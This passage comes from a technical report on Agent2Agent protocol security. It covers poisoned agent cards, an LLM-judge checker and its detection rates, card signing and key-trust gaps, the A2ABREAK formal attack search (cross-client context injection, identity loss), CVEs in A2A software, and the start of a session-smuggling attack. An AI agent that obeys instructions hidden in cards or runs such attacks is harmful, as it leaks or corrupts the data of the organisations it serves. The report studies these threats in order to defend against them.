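| | Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that moves cryptocurrency |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike characters or unusual encodings that disguise text |
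| | Context pollution | A harmful passage buried in a lot of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere other than it seems to |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details that hinder checks |

The types overlap. Disguised characters, for example, do no harm unless they hide something else on the list.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker called SECCARD, which examines a card before the client agent's model sees it. Its first layer discards any file that lacks the required fields. One of the second layer's two parts is a set of fixed rules that check for signs such as commands, superlatives, suspicious addresses, hidden characters, very long descriptions and skills whose wording has little in common with the agent's description. Each sign adds points, and a card is rated suspicious at 3 to 7 points and malicious at 8 or more. The rules are immune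 to prompt injection, but they cannot detect whether a claim is misleading, and they rated the Einstein card only "suspicious".

The other part is a language model acting as a judge, separate from the client agent. It has no tools or memory, so even if it follows an instruction in the card, it cannot send data anywhere. It receives the card's text between markers that label the text as untrusted, and returns one of the three verdicts. Language model judges rated the Einstein card malicious.

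The judge reads at most 6 kilobytes of selected fields. In over 95 per cent of the 310 cards, all the selected fields fit within that limit. An attacker could still place text past it, and Google's registry accepts cards of up to 10 kilobytes. The selection also leaves out the descriptions of extensions and login methods. A client that uses such a checker should therefore pass its own model only the text that the judge has read.

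To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the scan and made ten altered copies of each, one per attack type. They also had a language model write 260 harmful cards from scratch. Nine models served as judge with the same instructions. In the table, recall is the share of harmful cards that a judge caught, and a false positive is a benign card that it flagged. A verdict of "suspicious" on a card meant to be malicious did not count as a catch.

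| Judge | Recall, 600 altered cards | False positives, 60 originals | False positives, all 282 benign cards | Recall, 260 invented cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 28.4% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 73.8% |
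| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 26.7% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 56.8% | 26.7% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 5.0% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

Recall on the invented cards ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent, depending on which model was the judge. The three models small enough to run on a single workstation did worst, which is a problem for a company that does not want to send its partners' cards to an outside service. Boasting to manipulate rankings was among the harder things to recognise. GPT-5.5 caught 86 per cent of the invented cards that did this, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57 per cent, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo caught 17 per cent each.

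These figures are for the judge alone, without the fixed rules. They measure detection, not whether the cards would have fooled a client agent. The test did not include attackers who change their cards over time in response to the checker, a case left for future work.

### What a 1.7 per cent false-positive rate means

The headline result is GPT-5.5's 97.0 per cent recall with 1.7 per cent false positives. That false-positive rate is one wrongly flagged card out of 60, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 9 per cent. On all 282 benign cards from the scan, the same judge wrongly flagged 14, or 5.0 per cent, which is a safer estimate because the set is larger. Every judge did worse on the full set than on the 60 cards supposedly drawn from it at random, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the gap is far too large to be luck.

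Even 1.7 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. If *p* is the share of cards that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged cards that really are malicious is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Nobody knows *p*, the share of cards that are malicious. If it is 1 in 310, as in the scan, and all other cards are harmless, 100 of every 31,000 cards would be malicious. The judge would catch 97 of them but also flag about 525 of the 30,900 harmless ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be justified. At a false-positive rate of 5.0 per cent, there would be 1,545 false alarms, and only 6 per cent of all alarms would be justified.

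More of GPT-5.5's alarms are justified if the 27 suspicious cards count as ones a client should avoid. In the scan, it flagged 39 cards, and 25 of them (64 per cent) were among the 28 that the annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious. The checker's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether a company wants to block exaggeration as well as attacks.

Whether a company can handle the false alarms depends even more on how it finds its partners. A retailer with twenty approved brokers could expect about one false alarm at the 5 per cent rate, and someone can read the flagged card in a few minutes. A client that searches the open web for new agents would have to employ people to review the alarms or automatically reject many honest suppliers.

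The retailer could also use a simpler method, a routing table written by its own staff. Ghumare notes that A2A does not define what skills mean, so a client matches tasks to agents either by asking a model or by using its own table. If the retailer's table assigns each route and type of goods to particular brokers, ordinary code can choose among them, and the purchasing agent needs the card only for addresses and login methods. A broker's claims about its skills then do not affect the choice. However, someone has to keep the table up to date, and the agent will not discover a better broker by itself, which was part of the appeal of A2A.

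### Having a third party vouch for a skill

Checking the text of a card does not establish whether its claims are true. Lotfi and colleagues list "unattested skill claims" among the weaknesses they found in A2A. In their scenario, a malicious agent advertises skills in a sensitive field, such as medical records. A client selects it, logs in and sends confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, without breaking any rule of the protocol. If the client passes the result on to other agents, they may base their own work on it.

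Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent organisation attest to agents' skills. The attester would sign a statement tying one skill to one agent, its signing key and a period of validity, and the provider would attach that statement to its card. Before delegating a sensitive task, a client would have to check the attestation using keys from attesters it already trusted. It must not take the key from a link in the card, since a dishonest provider could link to its own key. The scheme could start as an optional extension to A2A.

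They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can search for cases in which a rule fails. The search found such a case with A2A's existing protections, but found none once attestation was added. This shows that the proposal works in the model, but not that a real attester would test skills competently or resist pressure from the providers who would presumably pay for the service.

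The more serious objection is that attesting a skill does not show how the agent will behave later, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. A remote agent can change while its card stays the same, so an attestation issued in March could still be valid in June for an agent that no longer works as tested. Cloaking causes a similar problem, because an agent can pass every test of its declared skills and still have a hidden function that nobody thought to test. Li and colleagues call for attestation too, but they also want clients to watch for behaviour that does not match the card, although an A2A client can observe only what crosses the connection.

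Professional licences have the same weakness, but people still find them useful. A customs broker's licence does not guarantee that next week's declaration will be right, but it keeps out some impostors, and the authority can revoke it. An attestation could work the same way if attesters withdrew it after misconduct and clients checked for withdrawals. It would suit narrow claims that an outsider can verify, such as a claim that a firm may file customs declarations in a given country. Before attesting to a skill like "finds the best carrier for any shipment", an attester would have to decide what the words mean.

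## Signed agent identity and what a signature proves

A list of approved brokers helps the retailer only if its purchasing agent can tell whether a card or connected server belongs to one of them. That involves five questions: who published the card, which legal organisation the publisher's key belongs to, which running agent answers the request, which model and settings that agent uses, and whether it deserves trust.

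### What each identity check answers

A2A systems can use three identity checks. The first is TLS, the encryption layer of HTTPS, in which the server presents a certificate where a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain name. The second is client authentication, in which the purchasing agent presents a credential to the broker's server. The third is a card signature, which ties the text of a card to a key.

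| Question | TLS certificate | Client authentication | Card signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the card? | Whoever controls the domain, if the client fetched the card from there | No answer | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Which legal organisation is behind the key? | Usually no answer, though some certificates name a company that the authority has checked | The customer to whom the server's owner gave the credential | No answer, unless the client already knows whose key it is |
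| Which running agent is at the other end? | A server for that domain, but not the program behind it | A program that holds the client's credential | No answer |
| Which model and settings does it use? | No answer | No answer | No answer, since the version number in the card is only the provider's claim |
| Does it deserve trust? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Client authentication works in the opposite direction from the other two, giving the broker information about the retailer. A server must authenticate every request in the way its card declares, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that A2A makes authentication optional, so a card may declare no login method. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, points out that API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity.

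TLS and card signatures complement each other. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for an open-source agent framework, TLS authenticates a connection, while a signature travels with the card and can still be verified after the card is stored or passed through a registry. If the retailer gets the broker's card from a registry, the signature can show that the address on the card is the one the broker published. TLS then shows that the connection reaches a server for that address.

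Neither check connects the key to a company the retailer could sue over lost pallets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between the organisations outside the protocol. In practice, the retailer finds out which company it is dealing with from the contract or a company register.

The question about the model is harder still. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which could show a customer what program the broker's server started. But that would reveal little about the model if the program sends its work to one on another firm's computers.

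### Signing the broker's card

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with the fields in a different order or with different spacing. The signer and the client must therefore first convert the card to the same string. Ghumare credits version 1.0 with settling how to do this. Section 8.4 of the specification gives the rules, and its text is the same in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* and in version 1.0.

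Suppose the broker's software holds this card, with a shortened web address:

```json
{
  "name": "Freight Broker",
  "description": "Books sea and road freight",
  "version": "2.1",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "broker.example/a2a", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
     "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
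  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "quote", "name": "Quote", "description": "Quotes a price",
     "tags": ["freight"]}
  ],
  "securityRequirements": [],
  "signatures": []
}
```

The software first omits unset fields. It removes the lists "extensions" and "securityRequirements" because they are optional and empty. It keeps "streaming": false because the broker set that value explicitly, and it keeps required fields even if they are empty. It then removes the "signatures" field, since a signature cannot cover itself.

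Next it puts the card into canonical form under RFC 8785, an internet standard that sorts the field names at every level, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes the way to write numbers and text. The result is a single line, broken up here to fit the page:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},
"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],
"description":"Books sea and road freight","name":"Freight Broker",
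"skills":[{"description":"Quotes a price","id":"quote","name":"Quote",
"tags":["freight"]}],"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC",
"protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"broker.example/a2a"}],"version":"2.1"}
```

The broker signs this line as a JSON Web Signature, a format that RFC 7515 defines. Its software writes a header with the signing algorithm ("alg"), the name of the key ("kid") and, optionally, an address where clients can fetch the public key ("jku"). It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a dot and signs the result with the private key. It then puts the header and the signature in the card's "signatures" field.

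To verify the card, a client reads the header, gets the public key named by "kid", and rebuilds the canonical line from the card it received. It then checks the signature against that line.

### What happens when one address changes

The specification gives RS256 as one example of a signing algorithm. RS256 first computes a fingerprint *h* of the signed text, a number that changes unpredictably if even one character changes. Leaving out some padding, the signature *s* is

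*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone with the public key, the numbers *e* and *n*, can compute *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives *h* back. The client compares this with its own fingerprint of the card.

As an example with small numbers, let *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, and let the fingerprint of the broker's card be 8. The signature is 8^27 mod 55 = 2. The client computes 2^3 mod 55 = 8, which matches the fingerprint it computed from the card, so it accepts the card.

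Suppose an attacker changes the address from "broker.example" to "br0ker.example" but keeps the old signature. The new line has a different fingerprint, say 13, but the client still gets 8 from the signature, so it rejects the card. To forge a matching signature, the attacker would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by *n*. That number is easy to find when *n* is 55, but real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find it without the private key.

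Adding spaces or reordering the fields does not break the signature, since the canonical form removes both changes. However, a correctly signed card can still fail verification because the specification is inconsistent about default values. Under its short list of verification steps, clients remove all properties with default values, but under its detailed rules they keep required fields even when those hold default values. If a card's required description is empty, a client that follows the short list will compute the wrong canonical form. New protocol fields could cause a similar problem. The specification recommends that software ignore fields it does not recognise, but a client that discards such a field before checking the card will reject a valid signature.

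These failures are safe in themselves, because the client rejects a good card rather than accepting a bad one. However, AG2's software gives the same error message for an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden algorithm. If staff see that message every time a partner updates its software, they may well switch the check off.

### Cards that name their own key

The client needs the right public key, and the specification allows it to fetch the key from the address in "jku" or take it from a store of trusted keys. Fetching it from "jku" is dangerous because a forger can copy the broker's card and insert another address. The forger then makes a new pair of keys, puts the public one on their own server, names that server in "jku" and signs the card. All the verification steps succeed, but they show only that the forger signed the card.

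Lotfi and colleagues list this "JWS Key Trust Model Gap" among their eleven findings, but they work out attacks only for three others. For skill attestations, their rule is that a client takes keys only from trust anchors (keys or authorities it chose in advance to trust). Applying the same rule to cards would close the gap there too.

The specification overstates what a signature proves. It describes signatures as a way to verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider", which is true only if the client already knows the provider's key. Ghumare writes, more carefully, that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. But his guide also describes a production client as fetching the key from the "jku" address, which is safe only if the client limits which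 addresses it will accept.

The software kits leave this decision to the developer. In AG2, the verifier passes "kid" and "jku" to a function that the developer writes, and the function returns a key. The manual's example is safe because it ignores both values and always returns one known key. A function that downloaded whatever key the card pointed to would approve forged cards, and the flaw would not be obvious from the code. The developer also supplies a list of permitted algorithms, so that an attacker cannot choose a weaker one in the header.

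A compromise is to accept a "jku" address only on the broker's own domain. The signature then depends on control of that domain. It adds little when the client fetches the card from the same domain over TLS, but it protects copies of the card that the client gets from a registry.

### Missing signatures and old cards

The A2A specification says that agent cards MAY be signed and that clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A card without signatures is still valid, so an attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such a card can satisfy the schema but fail the policy the recipient needs.

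A client can defend against stripped signatures by refusing unsigned cards from any partner that is supposed to sign. AG2's client does this once a developer gives it a verifier. It checks newly fetched cards, stored cards, and the fuller cards that some agents show after login. With a verifier, however, it cannot connect to a partner that does not sign. A retailer with twenty brokers can record which of them sign and set up each connection accordingly. A client searching the open web has no such record, so it must either reject every unsigned agent or remain vulnerable to stripped signatures.

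An attacker can also serve an old card with its genuine signature. Suppose the broker moved its agent to a new address last year and gave up the old one, which someone else now controls. The old card still verifies. The header fields that A2A defines include no issue or expiry date. The signature does cover the card's version number, but the client can detect an older version only if it has stored the latest number.

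TLS prevents this substitution when the client fetches the card from the broker's server, if that server has not been compromised. It does not protect against a dishonest registry or a stale copy on disk. The client can limit the age of stored cards and fetch a new one from the broker before an important task. The broker could add a signed expiry date, but clients would have to agree to check it, and the broker would have to re-sign the card regularly.

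### Stolen keys and sold domains

A thief with the broker's private key can sign a new card containing any address, and no check on the card will reveal the theft. AG2 therefore recommends keeping the key out of the program that serves the card, for example in a key management service that produces signatures without releasing the key. But AG2 also lets a server alter its card for each request and sign it again, so an intruder in such a server may be able to get false cards signed without seeing the key.

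The broker can change keys without interrupting its customers by signing its card with both the old key and the new one. Clients accept the card if either signature is valid, so a stolen old key remains useful against each client until that client stops trusting it. The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but section 8.4 does not define how they find out that a key has been revoked.

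A domain can change hands legally. If the broker closes and sells its domain, the buyer can get a valid TLS certificate within minutes, publish a card at the usual path and put a new key at the old "jku" address. A client that finds keys through the domain will accept the buyer's card. A client that stored the broker's old key will reject it, but will keep accepting cards signed with the old key, no matter who has that key now.

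### Where a client can get its trust anchors

The simplest method for partners with a contract is to exchange public keys when they sign it. The retailer's staff confirm the broker's key with a known contact and store it. This also identifies the company behind the key, at least as well as the contract does. But someone has to handle every new partner and every change of key, and the method doesn't help an agent that is looking for a broker it has never dealt with.

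**Certificate authorities** already solve part of the problem for TLS. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Some certificates cost more and also name a company, whose records the authority has checked. The JSON Web Signature format can carry a certificate, so a client could in principle trust card signatures the same way, but A2A's signing rules do not mention this option.

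A domain owner can publish an agent's public key in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, instead of on a web server. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, the DNS record contains the agent's address and public key, and the server at that address signs a web message with the matching private key. The client computes the key's name by hashing the key, so nobody can put a different key under the same name. The scheme shows which endpoint is responding, which a card signature does not. According to its documentation, possession of the key does not authenticate a user, authorise an action or describe what the agent can do. Someone who buys the domain could also replace the record.

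**Decentralised identifiers**, which the Agent Network Protocol uses to publish agents' keys, show by themselves only that the same party still controls the identifier. A separate document, called a verifiable credential, can show that an issuer such as a chamber of commerce has checked which company that party is. The retailer then has to decide which issuers to trust, much as it does with certificate authorities. The word "decentralised" can mislead, because one common type, did:web, is a web address written in another notation and depends on the same domain.

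AGNTCY's identity service works similarly. An organisation issues its agents signed credentials, called badges, and others check them against the organisation's published keys. The retailer must still establish that the issuing organisation is the broker it intends to deal with.

With **selective disclosure**, a broker can prove to a customer that it handles dangerous goods without showing competitors its full list of services. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed using the SD-JWT format with A2A for this purpose. The signer replaces each hidden statement with a hash computed from the statement and a random number, then signs the hashes. The broker can later reveal one statement with its random number, and the client recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. The random numbers stop the client from discovering the other statements by hashing guesses. The method,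 which earlier summaries call Agent-SD-JWT, does not supply a trust anchor, since the client still needs to know the signer's key. The draft was last revised on 2 March 2026 and is no longer active. Another draft, "agent-sd-card", has replaced it.

**A central registry** can enforce contact policies as well as list keys. In *SAGA* (2025), a research design, an entity called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents. When registering an agent, the user creates its TLS certificate and a set of access keys, and sets a policy on which other agents may contact it. The Provider enforces that policy, according to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026).

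To reach the broker's agent under SAGA, the purchasing agent asks the Provider, which checks the broker's policy and supplies a one-time key. The two agents use that key to establish a shared secret, and the broker's agent sends back an access token encrypted with it. When the token expires, the purchasing agent must return to the Provider for another one-time key. The broker can choose how long tokens last and how many keys to register. If 200 customers each used the broker's agent for ten hours a day and tokens lasted one hour, the broker would need about 2,000 one-time keys a day. If tokens lasted all day, it would need 200, but a stolen token would be useful for longer.

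SAGA gives users a clear way to cut off unwanted contact, which a card signature does not. But both companies have to register with the Provider, which can see who contacts whom and how often. If the Provider registers impostors or ignores the policies, its users have little protection. The 2026 follow-up addresses attacks by "Byzantine" adversaries, meaning participants that may break the rules in any way. Competing companies would also have to agree on who runs the Provider. Agreement seems plausible inside one company or a closed trade network, but much less so on the open web.

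| Source of trust | Whom the client must trust | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchanged with the contract | The partner and the staff who recorded its key | Manual work for each partner and key change | Possible with existing A2A software |
| Certificate authorities | The authorities on the client's list | Little for a domain, more for a checked company name | In use for TLS, not part of A2A's card signing rules |
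| Key in DNS | The domain's owner and its DNS operators | A DNS record and software to sign web messages | Published community specification |
| Decentralised identifiers with credentials | The credential issuers and whoever hosts the identifiers | New software and agreement on acceptable issuers | General standards exist, use between companies' agents is early |
| Selective disclosure | Whoever signs the hidden statements | A new card format and management of the random numbers | Individual IETF draft, since replaced |
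| AGNTCY's identity service | The organisation that issues the badges | Running or joining the service | Open-source software |
| SAGA | The central Provider | Registration and repeated requests for keys | Research prototype |

For the freight example, exchanging keys along with the contract is the best choice. It needs no new institution, and the retailer has to vet its brokers anyway. The other schemes become worthwhile when a company has too many partners for its staff to manage, or wants its agents to find new partners.

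### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST asked for views on a possible project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to AI agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It received over 600 formal replies, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

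*Back to the Future* draws on those replies. It argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them, and warns against the common habit of giving an agent its user's password. If the purchasing agent logs in as a member of the retailer's staff, the broker cannot tell the two apart, and neither can an investigator afterwards. The post recommends building on existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, so it can identify the program at the other end more precisely than an ordinary TLS certificate for a domain can.

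On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. A second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI) was still open for comments, and the centre had yet to draft a project description for the demonstration.

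The planned scope also limits what the project can do for A2A. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would focus mainly on companies that can see and control the agents in their own systems, where one administrator can issue all the identities. Between the retailer and the broker, people on each side must first decide whether to accept identities issued by the other side's administrator. If they do, SPIFFE lets the two organisations exchange trust anchors.

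In a comment under NIST's August post, the company Hushmesh argues that when agents work across organisations, each one brings its owner's operators, key management and other dependencies, which add up as more agents join the chain. Hushmesh concludes that agents need a new architecture, and it has a stake in that conclusion because it is developing one. The problem is still real, because even a verified key is only as reliable as the organisation that looks after it.

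## Attacks through messages, shared context and returned results

A purchasing agent can verify the broker's key, log in to the right server and still receive a harmful reply, because those checks only establish who is at the other end. The broker may be dishonest, or an intruder may control its server and use its real certificate and keys. The broker's agent may also have followed an instruction that a carrier hid in a rate sheet, without anyone at the broker noticing. In each case, the retailer's software receives a valid certificate, a valid card and a well-formed reply.

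The broker has the same problem in reverse, because every customer that logs in can send text to its agent. Authentication keeps strangers out and lets investigators trace a message to a customer afterwards, but it cannot detect harmful messages.

### An attacker who follows every rule

Lotfi and colleagues built A2ABREAK to find attacks that remain possible when everyone obeys the A2A specification. Their attacker logs in properly, sends only valid messages, and can act as a client, a remote agent or an intermediary. Everyone, including the attacker, follows every MUST and SHOULD in the specification and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signed cards. An attack that works under these conditions therefore cannot be the result of careless programming.

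The tool works in three stages, and people check the output between them. It relies mostly on two Anthropic language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. First, it breaks the text of version 1.0 into 929 short formal statements. For example, an agent must reject a message whose context and task do not match, and the tool writes this rule as a condition, a trigger and a result.

Second, it joins the 283 statements that describe a change of state into a state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the events that lead from one to another. The raw map had 245 transitions. After the tool merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.

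Third, a model searches the map for weak points, such as a step without a permission check, and tries to build an attack from each. Another pass then tries to refute each attack by retracing its steps on the map and looking for any rule that would stop it.

Five search runs produced 17 different candidates, and the automatic check rejected one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and threw out four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3 per cent (11 of 15).

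The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6 per cent. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds, and this score is only possible if recall is 100 per cent. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so the score does not measure how many the tool missed.

The tool may well have missed some attacks, because it would miss any that depend on a transition it failed to recover. To test the first two stages, Lotfi and colleagues ran the tool on the 14 protocols in PSMBench, a benchmark of manually checked state machines that two of the team had helped to create. The tool recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions when a language model judged which labels meant the same thing.

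The map does seem to help, though. When Opus 4.6 received only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks. A full run of A2ABREAK costs about $41 in model fees, so both the maintainers and an attacker could afford to repeat it for every new version of the protocol.

| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills that nobody has checked | Confidentiality, integrity |
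| Discovery | Key trust gap | A card points to the key that clients use to verify it | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client starts a task in another client's context | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream keeps sending updates to a client that has lost its access | Confidentiality |
| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity | A client cannot confirm that the pieces of a streamed artifact are complete and unaltered | Integrity |
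| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task changes between the server's check of a request and its action on it | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | A remote agent sends notifications to an address that nobody has verified | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | Scope amplification | A request for authorisation during a task leads to wider access than the task needs | Confidentiality, integrity |
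| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Agents further down the chain cannot tell who made the original request | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents that delegate to each other in a circle wait for each other forever | Availability |
| Interruption | No timeout | A task that needs input or authorisation can wait forever | Availability |

The paper works through the attacks for skill claims, context injection and identity loss. For the other eight, it gives only a title, the relevant sections of the specification and the type of harm, and leaves the details to an online repository, so their severity is harder to judge.

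### One customer in another's conversation

The retailer's context with the broker might hold its spending limit of EUR 5,000, details of past shipments and its consent to a customs filing. Suppose a competitor that also uses the broker learns the identifier of that context. The attack would go as follows:

1. The competitor logs in to the broker's server with its own valid credential.
2. It sends a message with the retailer's context identifier and no task identifier. The specification lets clients start a new task in an existing context this way.
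3. The broker's server has to reject a message whose context and task do not match. This message names no task, so nothing conflicts, and the server creates a new one.
4. The broker's agent loads the stored history into its language model and answers the competitor with the retailer's information in view.

The competitor's message also stays in the history. If it includes a new delivery address, the model may treat that address as the retailer's own request when the retailer sends its next task. The competitor can add more messages later.

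Tasks have better protection. The A2A Protocol specification lists access to another user's task among the requests that a server must refuse, and it forbids the server to reveal that the task exists. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the List Tasks operation introduced in version 1.0 returns only tasks that the caller is authorised to see. The competitor would therefore not see the retailer's tasks if it listed those in the retailer's context, but the answer to a message it sent to that context could still draw on them.

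The attack works only if the competitor knows the identifier. Nobody could guess a long random one, but the specification does not treat context identifiers as secrets. Servers may accept identifiers that clients make up, and a retailer might use its order number. Identifiers also end up in log files.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and reject messages from any client that is neither that owner nor a participant the owner has authorised. They tested this rule in Alloy, which they also used for skill attestation. The search found a way for one client to enter another's context under A2A's existing protections, but found none after they added the ownership rule. They ran the same kind of test for identity loss in TLA+, a similar language.

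Recording an owner for each context would not fully solve the problem in the freight example. The customs agent receives only the broker's credential, so it would record the broker as the owner of every context the broker opens. If the broker's agent mixed up two customers' contexts, the customs agent could not detect the error. To do so, it would need the retailer's identity to be passed along the chain.

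### Flaw or design choice

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A project. They write that the project's technical steering committee has responded and that they are working with it on changes to the specification, but they give no details of the response.

The maintainers had already discussed the context problem a few months earlier. In March 2026 the developer amit-raut proposed a change to the project's Python software kit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, after confirming the problem in version 0.3.25. With the new check switched on, the server would treat the first caller to use a context as its owner and reject other callers. An automated review found that the server kept the list of owners only in memory, so after a restart an attacker could claim someone else's context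 by using it first.

One maintainer replied that the protocol does not tie a context to a single user and that its authorisation model is "entirely up to the agent developer". Another explained that the kit for version 1.0 tracks who owns each task but stores nothing by context. It passes the context identifier to the developer's own code, which can also look up who the caller is. The second maintainer did fix "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample programs, so developers who copied the earlier samples may have the problem without knowing it. The proposal was still open in May 2026.

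It is reasonable to leave the rule to developers, because several people at the retailer may want to work in the same context. However, Lotfi and colleagues decided in advance to count a protection as missing even if the specification vaguely leaves it to implementers.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, use more cautious labels in their study of A2A, MCP and three other agent protocols. They report a violation only when something breaks a MUST requirement. If the specification never mentions a protection, they call its absence a design gap. Context ownership would probably count as a design gap.

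Even that depends on how one reads section 13.1 of the specification. Lotfi and colleagues read its requirements as covering only operations on tasks. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the section requires an authorisation check, scoped to the caller, on every A2A operation. On that reading, a server that lets the competitor into the retailer's context may already be violating the specification. If specialists disagree about this, ordinary developers will too, and the project could easily add an explicit sentence about contexts.

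A2ABREAK found gaps in the protocol's text, but Lotfi and colleagues did not attack any running agents. A broker can fix several of the gaps without waiting for a new version of the protocol, by recording who owns each context, setting time limits for waiting tasks and closing a customer's open streams when it withdraws that customer's access. It cannot fix identity loss on its own, because every firm in the chain has to pass on the same information.

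MCP's Python kit had a similar flaw in its handling of tasks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52870*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the kit's experimental task feature did not record who had created a task, so any connected client could read or cancel other clients' tasks. A single update, version 1.27.2, was enough to fix this because the kit itself handled the tasks. In A2A, each developer writes the code that stores contexts, so no single update can fix every implementation.

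### Flaws in A2A software

Some agents are vulnerable because of ordinary programming mistakes. In December 2025, Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* predicted that A2A software kits would at first have many easily found data-handling bugs, which would quickly become rarer. The flaws below are listed in CVE, the public register of security flaws. This is not a complete list, and none of the flaws is in the protocol itself.

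The most instructive example is CVE-2026-47391, a flaw in a sample A2A server that came with PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026), the server accepted network requests without a login, and its model had a calculator tool that ran any input as Python code. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore send a message that led the model to run arbitrary code. Testers confirmed this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. PraisonAI fixed it in version 4.6.40. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, but a customer with a valid login could still have sent the same message.

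CVE-2026-4810 affected Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents. Missing authentication allowed an outsider to run code on the server, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-4810* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3. Google patched it in version 1.28.1, but customers had to redeploy their agents to get the fix. The third, CVE-2025-6167, is a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. It affected python-a2a, a library from an independent developer, and Mend.io's *CVE-2025-6167* (2025) lists version 0.5.6 as the fix.

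The context problem in the A2A project's own kit had no CVE number when amit-raut reported it. The label used in the proposal, A2A-INJ-01, came from amit-raut.

### Steering a client over a long session

A remote agent can also do harm through conversation alone, even if all the software works as intended. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a remote agent inserts extra requests between the client's question and the final answer.

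The client in the demonstration was a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and profile and trade shares. The remote agent was a research assistant, supposedly for summarising company news. The researchers built both with Google's Agent Development Kit and connected them over A2A. According to Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of the post, the client ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the remote agent on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

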